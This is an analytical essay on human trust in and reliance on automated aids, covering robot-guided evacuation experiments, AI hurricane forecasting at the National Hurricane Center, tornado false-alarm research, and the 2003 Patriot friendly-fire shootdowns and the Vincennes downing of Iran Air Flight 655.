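Computerworld reports the result for the robot that broke down, and The Daily Dot reports how many people entered the dark room or stayed with the robot. Subtracting the other groups from the totals Robinette gave R&D World gives the result for the immobilised robot. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) counts one more person among those who followed or stood by the robot. Only half of the 26 people in the main experiment had seen the robot go wrong, although Computerworld reports that all of them had.

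Bad guidance on the way to the room made no visible difference to whether people followed the robot out. Only 13 people received bad guidance, so the true share who would follow could be as low as about 75%, which would still be high given that the robot had just got lost.

Following the robot may not have been a mistake. In the main experiment it pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come through, so suggesting another way out was sensible. The clearest over-reliance came in a separate test of six people, two of whom headed into a dark room blocked by furniture. Two others stood by the robot when they should have been leaving the building. Six people are too few for a reliable rate. The experiment also had no group without a robot, so it cannot show how many people would have taken the marked exit on their own. People usually prefer a familiar door,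 which suggests that the robot changed where many of them went.

### What the volunteers said

Most of those who had seen the robot's early mistake said they had noticed it. Many had not noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Some said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, and several attributed the risk to the experiment. On a questionnaire, they rated the emergency low for realism.

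When asked about trust, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that participants worked out this answer afterwards from what they had done. If so, the experiment is good evidence that people relied on the robot, but not that they trusted it.

### The same robot on a screen

The researchers had expected people to abandon the bad robot, because many had done so in their computer-based studies. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot led them straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or stopped with no exit in sight, and it behaved the same way in both mazes.

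In one experiment, 106 participants could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. In another, 129 participants had to act as if the emergency were real and would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The last two rows of the table cover only people who had used the robot in the first maze.

| | Bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot in the first maze | 85% | 70% |
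| Used it again after good guidance | 25 of 30 (83%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Used it again after bad guidance | 42 of 60 (70%) | about half of 60 |

In both experiments, the share of participants who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points after it guided them badly. Yet most of those playing for a bonus kept using it. Some thought a poor guide was better than none, and others were curious about what it would do next.

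The emergency version seems to have made people more careful, both at the start and after a failure. But the researchers ran the two experiments separately, and the emergency robot looked different, with arms and signs, so the stakes alone may not explain the difference.

Wagner and colleagues also describe a simulation closer to the 2016 experiment, in which a robot guided people to a meeting room before an emergency began. Again, far fewer people followed the robot in the emergency if it had taken a roundabout route to the room.

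### Why smoke and screen gave different results

Neither time pressure nor a label is enough to explain why nobody stopped relying on the robot in the smoke. Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot became an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under time pressure. But the mazes also put people under time pressure, with an on-screen countdown, and the robot in the emergency version also carried signs identifying it as an emergency guide. About half of those it misled still stopped relying on it.

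Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress made the volunteers fix on the most obvious route, the one the robot was pointing to. They cite research which found that people in emergencies become passive and accept directions. This explanation fits the many volunteers who overlooked the exit sign, but not those who said they felt no danger. Wagner and colleagues also acknowledge that people who never realised they had a choice may not have been trusting the robot.

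The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, participants threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video.

Another possibility is that the volunteers were trusting the experimenters, who had asked them to follow this robot only minutes earlier. They might reasonably have thought the request still applied. A reader makes a similar suggestion in a comment on *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier asks whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. Testing this would separate the robot's influence from people's general willingness to follow directions.

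In a related study by Booth and colleagues, participants did not know they were in an experiment, so trust in an experimenter cannot explain their behaviour. A robot outside a locked student dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. When it posed as a food delivery robot, people who were alone let it in about 80% of the time. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. People therefore sometimes defer to robots without an experimenter or an alarm, but opening a door for a robot is a favour and does not require believing its advice.

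Finally, the volunteers may have believed that the fire was staged. Wagner and colleagues reply that participants followed the robot whether or not they found the experiment realistic. But all 26 people in the main experiment followed it, so their realism ratings cannot show whether doubting the fire made people more likely to follow. Everyone in the maze experiments also knew that the danger was imaginary, but choosing a bad guide could lose them the game, and many badly wanted to win. Someone in the building who thought the fire was staged had nothing to lose by following the robot. These different stakes explain the difference between the experiments' results at least as well as stress does, and the 2016 experiment cannot rule this explanation out.

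### Later evacuation experiments

In the 2016 experiment, each volunteer had only the robot for guidance during the emergency. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) added a crowd in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. Online participants followed a robot through a virtual office, where it made obvious mistakes. When an emergency began, animated people ran one way and the robot pointed the other way.

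In an earlier experiment in a virtual office, 12% of participants followed the robot when it gave no message, while 78% followed the crowd. Researchers then tested four messages in the same virtual office, on about 60 people each. When the robot asked "would you like to follow me?", 22% did. The share was 25% when it added "because I am a robot", 32% with "because I am an emergency robot" and 44% with "because I know the closest exit". Only the last two results differed significantly from the earlier result with no message.

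The two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive message was false. Participants could not have known this, and a claim about the exit was relevant to their decision. But the result shows how easily a robot can gain followers without becoming more accurate. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

Nayyar and colleagues planned to repeat their experiments in person in 2020 but postponed them because of COVID-19. A later in-person study, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), filmed 14 people as a robot guided them out. It was designed to predict how evacuees move, and its sample was too small to establish how often the public would follow a robot that guides them poorly.

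Convincing emergencies are hard to stage because researchers cannot put people in real danger, and the more they warn participants beforehand, the less surprising the emergency will be. Wagner's group has therefore turned to virtual reality. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a robot shows a participant around a university building, makes two wrong turns, and is still with them when a gunman starts shooting. The robot then advises the participant to hide instead of using nearby exits, and finally tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the gunman.

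The design fixes two weaknesses of the 2016 experiment. In one condition the robot switches off when the shooting starts, which shows what people do unaided. Participants also learn beforehand that they may go anywhere and use any exit. However, they are warned during the consent procedure that the program might include a life-threatening emergency, and they know no virtual bullet can kill them. The researchers are adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt.

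Holbrook and colleagues write that participants take the crisis seriously and behave much as people did in earlier real-world studies, but they give no figures for how many followed the robot. One of the two studies they call real-world is the online experiment with the crowd. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), also from Wagner's group, says earlier work has "definitely demonstrated" a tendency to overtrust evacuation robots. That claim is too strong, because none of these later studies reports repeating the comparison between a good robot and a bad one in person. The evidence that people ignore a robot's mistakes in a physical emergency still comes mainly from the 2016 volunteers.

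### Meeting an aid only once

In a fire, people can die if they follow a robot to the wrong exit or ignore one that is leading them to a safe exit. Unlike a dispatcher or a radiologist, evacuees put themselves at risk with their decision. This gives them a strong reason to choose well but doesn't help them tell which choice is right.

People following the robot learn whether it was right only when they reach the exit, too late for the feedback to be useful, and they don't know how often it is wrong. The volunteers had only one earlier trip to judge it by, and how much that should have changed their minds depends on what they believed beforehand. By the rule applied earlier to the mammography experiment, someone who initially considered every accuracy equally likely would put the robot's chance of being right at one in three after a single failure. Someone as confident as if they had already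 seen 17 successes and one failure would lower their estimate only from 90% to 86%. It can therefore be reasonable to ignore one mistake. People may well assume that a building's owners would not install an emergency robot unless it worked, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still be able to find the exits.

Even in an emergency, a person can quickly look for an exit sign or see that a room is dark and full of furniture. But many volunteers did not look for a sign, and two of the six volunteers the robot directed to the dark room went in. A good robot would be most useful for telling evacuees what they cannot check themselves, such as whether there is a fire beyond the next door.

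Members of the public who encounter an aid only once will probably judge it by its appearance, what it tells them and what other people are doing, because they have little other information. They may follow a faulty robot when they see no other guide, or ignore a reliable one when a crowd runs the other way, so designers can't count on them to catch a robot's errors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the 2016 paper's conclusion that such robots must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. An experimenter told five people that the robot was broken, and all five still followed it, so a warning beforehand may not be enough. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

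## Storm forecasters and the public they warn

Few people will follow a guide robot out of a fire more than once, but a hurricane forecaster gets new computer predictions every six hours and learns within days how accurate they were. Residents who receive storm warnings learn much less about their accuracy. A family can receive occasional tornado warnings for decades without seeing a tornado.

Forecasters and residents also place their trust in different things. Forecasters use decision aids, some of which are now AI models. Residents mostly get warnings from human forecasters who have consulted these aids, so research on false tornado warnings is about trust in people with automated guidance rather than in a machine. The results may not apply to earthquake alerts, because software detects the first shaking and sends the alert before anyone could review it.

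### How the Hurricane Center scores its forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and maximum wind speed of storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific up to five days ahead. Forecasters have three hours to prepare each forecast, using many computer models as guidance. The traditional models solve physical equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Some take so long to run that their newest results arrive too late, and forecasters instead use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

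Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how the Center checks its forecasts. After the season, it compares them with the "best track", a reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual wind speeds. Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill:

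skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the behavior of past storms and of the current one, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. The Center also compares models only on the same set of forecasts, so a model's results cannot look better because it was unavailable for the hardest storms.

The Center first used AI weather models in its daily work during the 2025 season. These models learn patterns from past weather instead of solving physical equations. The table gives average errors for the Atlantic that year, with track errors in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

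| | Track, 1 day | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 1 day | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| HCCA (weighted combination of models) | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| European model (physics) | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
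| American GFS model (physics) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

DeepMind's three-day track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. The gap in skill was narrower, 77% for DeepMind against 72% for the official forecast, which may be why Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind as only slightly better. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that DeepMind's researchers claim a gain of about a day, meaning three-day forecasts are now as good as two-day forecasts used to be. The Atlantic figures fit that claim, since the European model's average error at two days was 65.2 nautical miles, about the same as DeepMind's at three.

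The results were more mixed in the eastern Pacific, where DeepMind's five-day track error was 22% smaller than the official forecast's, but the official forecast was more accurate on wind speed at every lead time.

These comparisons cover a single season, and DeepMind was not available for the first two of the Atlantic's 13 storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share errors, so the 103 three-day track forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. The forecasters had also seen DeepMind's predictions when they wrote the official forecast, so it does not measure how well people can forecast alone.

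Accuracy also varies greatly between AI models. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted tracks better than the centre's physics-based model in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity. Forecasters therefore had reason to trust the AI model on tracks but not on intensity, rather than to trust or distrust AI in general.

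### How far forecasters rely on the AI

*Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (Norcross, 2026) reports that Google let the Center's forecasters test DeepMind's model on past storms before the 2025 season, and that the model gained credibility as the season went on. In October, forecasters were confident enough to predict that Hurricane Melissa would grow from Category 1, the weakest class of hurricane, to Category 5, the strongest. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that the Center had never made such a forecast so early in a hurricane's life, and that its forecasters cited DeepMind as a reason for their confidence. Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 about three days after the forecast.

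Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, told Freedman that performance over a whole season mattered more than success with one storm. In 2026, the Center added DeepMind to some of the model combinations it uses for guidance. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to September 6, DeepMind had predicted storm tracks better than every other publicly available model and the official forecast. These preliminary figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, which completes its own verification only after the season.

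Hurricane Isaias, in October 2026, is the clearest case of forecasters relying on AI. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the Center kept its forecasts close to DeepMind's from the start, while the physics-based models disagreed with one another and generally predicted a weaker storm on a different track. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models first sent Isaias towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind and the Center correctly predicted that it would come ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 hurricane.

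Michael Brennan, the Center's director, said it relied on DeepMind because the model had performed well so far and its predictions changed less from one run to the next than those of the physics-based models. Consistency is weaker evidence than past performance, because a model can be consistently wrong. But forecasters can see consistency before the storm arrives, and residents and officials find it easier to plan around a forecast that does not keep changing. According to The Straits Times, Dan Brown, who heads the Center's operations division, told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs and that specialists have to judge which suit a particular storm.

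None of this measures reliance the way the experiments on radiologists and physicians did. A close match between the official forecast and DeepMind's could mean that the forecaster reached the same conclusion from other evidence. To calculate the weight of advice, the Center would have to record each forecaster's prediction before they saw DeepMind's.

The error figures show that forecasters were not simply copying DeepMind in 2025. Copying it would have made their three-day track errors in the Atlantic 18% smaller, but would have raised their three-day wind errors in the eastern Pacific from 10.5 to 12.9 knots. Calling the track result under-reliance would be unfair, because the model was new and forecasters could not know in July what the verification would show in March. Combinations of models also usually do better than any single one, so giving DeepMind only part of the weight was sensible,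 even though it happened to work badly that year for tracks up to three days ahead.

Reliance on the model has grown even though experts do not fully understand it. KJZZ quotes Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, saying that not knowing why it gets the right answer "makes us a little uncomfortable". Hogsett said that forecasters were becoming more used to trusting AI models even though they understand them less well than traditional ones. The clinicians who used the sepsis system TREWS also came to trust it by watching it work.

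### What forecasters want from a new model

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters at the National Weather Service, which issues US tornado warnings. Each forecaster examined one of two experimental AI products, one that predicted severe hail and another that predicted the type of thunderstorm that would form. The forecasters rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, thought aloud while reading six pieces of information about it, and then rated it again.

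Initial ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. Figures on how often the product had been right raised trust for 14 of the 16, more than any other information that all of them saw. Details of the AI technique raised it for 13. Information about the developers raised it for 11, partly because the team included working forecasters. Forecasters were most divided over learning that one product had been trained on one weather model's output but was now using another's. This raised trust for four of the nine who read it and lowered it for two.

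One forecaster said they would not necessarily believe a model until they had tried it a few times themselves, however well it had done elsewhere. Others described building up a mental library of which models do well in which conditions. Some saw no need to know how a model reached its answers if it performed well, while others wanted to know at first but cared less once they trusted it. Cains and colleagues conclude that trust develops over time.

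Some forecasters saw material that called the product AI, and others saw material that called it new guidance. The researchers found no meaningful difference in how the two groups judged it. This is weak evidence that forecasters do not dislike AI as such, because 16 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of the label, and the version without the label still mentioned techniques that some forecasters recognised as AI.

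The interviews were about trust, and nobody tested whether the forecasters would catch the products' errors. Forecasters who gave medium or high ratings often said that the product's output matched their own understanding of how storms behave. This is a reasonable first check, but it is also a reason for concern, because a forecaster who believes a model only when its output matches her expectations will gain little from it and may miss errors that she and the model share. Isaias was valuable evidence partly because DeepMind's forecast was right when it differed from those of the familiar models.

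### Do false alarms cost lives?

A tornado warning means people should take shelter at once. The Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About 75% of warnings in the United States have been false alarms. This share is called the false-alarm ratio and equals one minus the positive predictive value. Roughly one warning in four is therefore correct, compared with about 18% of the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen. Even a correct warning covers many people whom the tornado never reaches.

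Forecasters have long feared that residents who hear too many false alarms will stop taking shelter. Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, using data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. False alarms are more common in some parts of the country than in others, so they used a regression to estimate how the number of people a tornado killed or injured varied with the local false-alarm ratio, holding constant other influences such as the tornado's strength and how much advance warning people had.

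They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, roughly the difference between an average area and one with noticeably more false alarms, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that a national fall in false alarms over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

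A higher threshold for issuing warnings produces fewer false alarms, but it also misses more tornadoes and gives people less time. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and advance warning had effects of about the same size on casualties, so they concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one for the other. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that the Weather Service later raised its threshold, which led to fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but by his own 2009 estimates, the lives saved and lost should roughly cancel out.

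The 2009 study's weakness is its lack of data on what people did. Its conclusion that people in some areas ignored warnings is based on deaths and injuries. If areas with more false alarms are also more dangerous in some way that the regression doesn't account for, the study will overstate the effect of false alarms.

### What residents think the false-alarm rate is

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county, and asked whether they had taken any protective action. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have acted, which supports Simmons and Sutter.

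However, the actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were (the correlation was only 0.075). It is hard to see how false alarms could teach people to ignore warnings if people have so little idea how many there have been. Perhaps people remember that nothing happened last time without thinking of it as a false alarm. When asked what the term meant, 41% described a prediction that did not come true, while 35% described a warning given without good reason. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect whether people take shelter. The sample was also far from typical. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and 31% of respondents were over 65, more than twice the share in the counties' populations.

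Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect on behaviour. They surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and compared their answers with their counties' warning records. People again misjudged the false-alarm ratio; on average, they thought warnings were more accurate than they were. This time, neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action.

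People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act on a warning, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. But their belief may not have caused them to act. Someone who takes shelter from a tornado that never comes is more likely to notice the false alarm than someone who ignored the warning, so acting on warnings could make false alarms seem more common.

The study was unlikely to detect a modest effect of the actual false alarm ratio. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, and the average ratio was about 87%. With so many counties near the maximum, the ratio varied little between them. In counties with few warnings, the ratio also depends heavily on chance.

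Earlier research is divided too. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer false alarms did not significantly increase compliance with winter weather warnings. They also cite a survey that linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service and weaker intentions to respond. On balance, false alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In laboratory experiments, people's responses fell clearly as the share of true alarms fell, but most residents get too few warnings, and too little information about them, to know that share.

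### Who finds out that the advice was wrong

When a forecaster relies on a bad model, most of the harm falls on residents, who may evacuate unnecessarily or have too little time to prepare. A resident who ignores a correct tornado warning may die, while obeying a false one usually takes less than an hour. That time still adds up across a country. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. Warnings then covered whole counties. Warning only the area in a storm's path disturbs fewer people without delaying warnings to those in danger.

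Hurricane forecasters get better feedback on outcomes than almost any other users of decision aids. They issued more than 500 forecasts for the two oceans in 2025 and could check each against what the storm did, after 12 hours for the shortest range and five days for the longest. A hurricane takes the same path whatever the forecaster predicts, so forecasters can score the advice they rejected as well as the advice they followed. By contrast, a doctor who gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert changes the outcome, and so may never know whether the alert was right.

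This feedback is weakest for the storms that matter most. Even in 2025, when the share was unusually high, rapid strengthening accounted for only about 10% of Atlantic forecasts. An AI model trained on past storms might fail on one unlike any of them, and forecasters would have few earlier cases to help them anticipate the failure.

Residents get very little feedback on tornado warnings. Trainor and colleagues point out that no official tells the public that a warning was false, or why. If a tornado hits the next town, the Weather Service counts the warning as correct, but a family that saw only rain may remember it as a false alarm.

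A forecaster cannot check a five-day prediction in advance but can compare it with other models, satellite images and measurements from aircraft. A resident who receives a warning has only minutes to act. People often look for more information first, which may help if the storm is still some distance away but delays them from taking shelter. The Weather Service, the Red Cross and the federal emergency agency therefore advise most people to shelter immediately.

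Hurricane forecasts and tornado warnings are also wrong in different ways. A hurricane forecast is almost never exactly right, but forecasters can use years of verification to estimate well how large the error is likely to be. The Center sizes the circles that form the cone on its public maps so that two-thirds of its track errors over the previous five years would have fallen inside them. Residents who receive a tornado warning get no such measure of error. They are told to take shelter, and in three out of four cases no tornado comes.

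## Air defence crews: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

An air-defence crew may serve for years without firing at a real target, whereas hurricane forecasters can check hundreds of predictions a year against what the storms did. The crew has to decide, sometimes within a minute, whether a symbol on a screen is an attacker or a harmless aircraft. Two failures come up repeatedly in writing about trust in military automation, and they look like opposites. In 2003, US Army crews acted on wrong classifications by the Patriot missile system and shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. In 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was diving towards them, but the ship's computers had accurate data showing that it was climbing.

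### How Patriot classified aircraft

Patriot's software tracks every object its radar detects and helps the crew decide which ones to shoot at. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how much of this work a crew can leave to the software. Operators can label each object as friendly, unknown or hostile, or let the software label it. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the software ranks the threatening targets and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic mode the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide.

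The classification depends partly on a radio check called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but getting no reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment can fail.

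The software also looked for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters and so threaten the battery itself. It recognised them by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry. The criteria were very broad because they covered many different missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

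### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

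Several safeguards had failed at once. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedures for aircraft without IFF. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment, although these might not have helped if the Tornado's IFF had no power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of which aircraft were in the area.

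The Register (2004) quotes a description of the American troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The board's summary calls the crew fully trained but criticises the content of their training. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, not the specific ones they would meet in Iraq, and did not teach them how to spot a false alarm. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

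Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 as Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports in the public summary of its review that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The summary does not describe the crew's decision, so the Tornado is the better case for studying reliance. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the pilot responded by bombing a radar.

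The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. This created the same base-rate problem seen with patients, because if the system had mistaken just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced as many false targets as real ones.

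The two aircraft were 18% of the 11 targets the summary describes. The nine genuine targets were all ballistic missiles, and the summary mentions no real anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, every "anti-radiation missile" label was false.

### Was this automation bias?

John Hawley, who studied Patriot for the Army Research Laboratory, attributes the crews' behaviour to the Army's habits. Kahn and colleagues report that he criticised training based on rote drills instead of practice in making judgements, and argued that a semi-automatic system is in effect fully automatic if its operators are poorly trained. They add that Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. They also write that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the launch.

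*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats the two shootdowns as examples of automation bias. Under the paper's definition, a person shows automation bias only if they ignored, or did not look for, available evidence against the aid. The paper says the operators complied despite having seen that some of the displays were wrong. That would meet the definition, but the British summary does not describe operators noticing such errors in the Tornado case.

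The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check with an IFF query, and the result agreed with the software. But this was not independent evidence, because the software had already treated the missing reply as a sign of a missile. Radiologists make a similar mistake when they count an AI's agreement as separate evidence. The Patriot crew would have needed a data link or more time to find independent evidence.

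Automation bias therefore describes how the Army used Patriot better than it describes what this crew did. The Army had chosen to rely on broad criteria in skies full of friendly aircraft and trained its crews to do the same. For a crew with one minute and no other source of information, following the system may have been a reasonable policy. The Defense Science Board considered the whole design suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for the war in Iraq.

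### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a radar to computers, displays and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with its crew's testimony. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation.

On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The departure airport also served the Iranian military, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack that weekend. The airliner's route took it towards the ship. A member of the ship's crew labelled the plane "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast.

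About three minutes after take-off, an operator announced a possible F-14 after seeing a Mode II code of 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Mode II is a military form of IFF, and the Airbus had no equipment for it. The airliner was replying in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. The operator's IFF unit kept checking the distance he had first set, near the airport, unless he adjusted it by hand. The investigators thought it might have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there while the airliner flew on.

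A sailor then looked for the flight in the published schedule and did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, the time difference between the airport and Dubai, and the flight's delay.

The crew sent repeated radio warnings, some addressed to an "Iranian F-14", and got no answer. Captain Will Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Then operators began to report that the aircraft was descending. Rogers decided to fire seven minutes after the ship had first detected the aircraft. The table compares the data on the tapes at about the time of launch with the ship's report later that day.

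| | Aegis data | Ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Aircraft | No type identified | F-14 |

The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. In roughly the last minute, the ship reported altitudes of 10,500 and then 12,500 feet, so someone was reading the correct figures while others were warning of a descent.

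### Did the crew reject the computer?

The first official account repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. When his findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data.

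Kahn and colleagues go further and present the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, which amounts to algorithm aversion. They cite a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings* and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. The investigation contradicts this. In his endorsement of Fogarty's report, Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its data were accurate, but a person had to work out what they meant. A Mode III reply was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and flew along civilian routes.

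Some evidence supports the charge that the crew neglected good data. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats could have seen on the readout in front of him that the aircraft was climbing, but he passed on his colleagues' reports without looking. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data meant nothing to him.

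That remark describes trust in colleagues, though it may sound like contempt for the computer. Aegis gave the crew no advice about the aircraft's identity that they could have overridden. The investigators found that the system had been working exceptionally well and reported no sign that the crew distrusted it. The mistaken F-14 identification began when an operator trusted an electronic signal. The Vincennes crew relied too much on one piece of automated information and overlooked another.

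The crew's expectations explain their error better than aversion to automation does. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", a form of confirmation bias in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive facts that do not fit. Once the crew believed that an F-14 was attacking, they expected it to descend. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the F-14 label remained.

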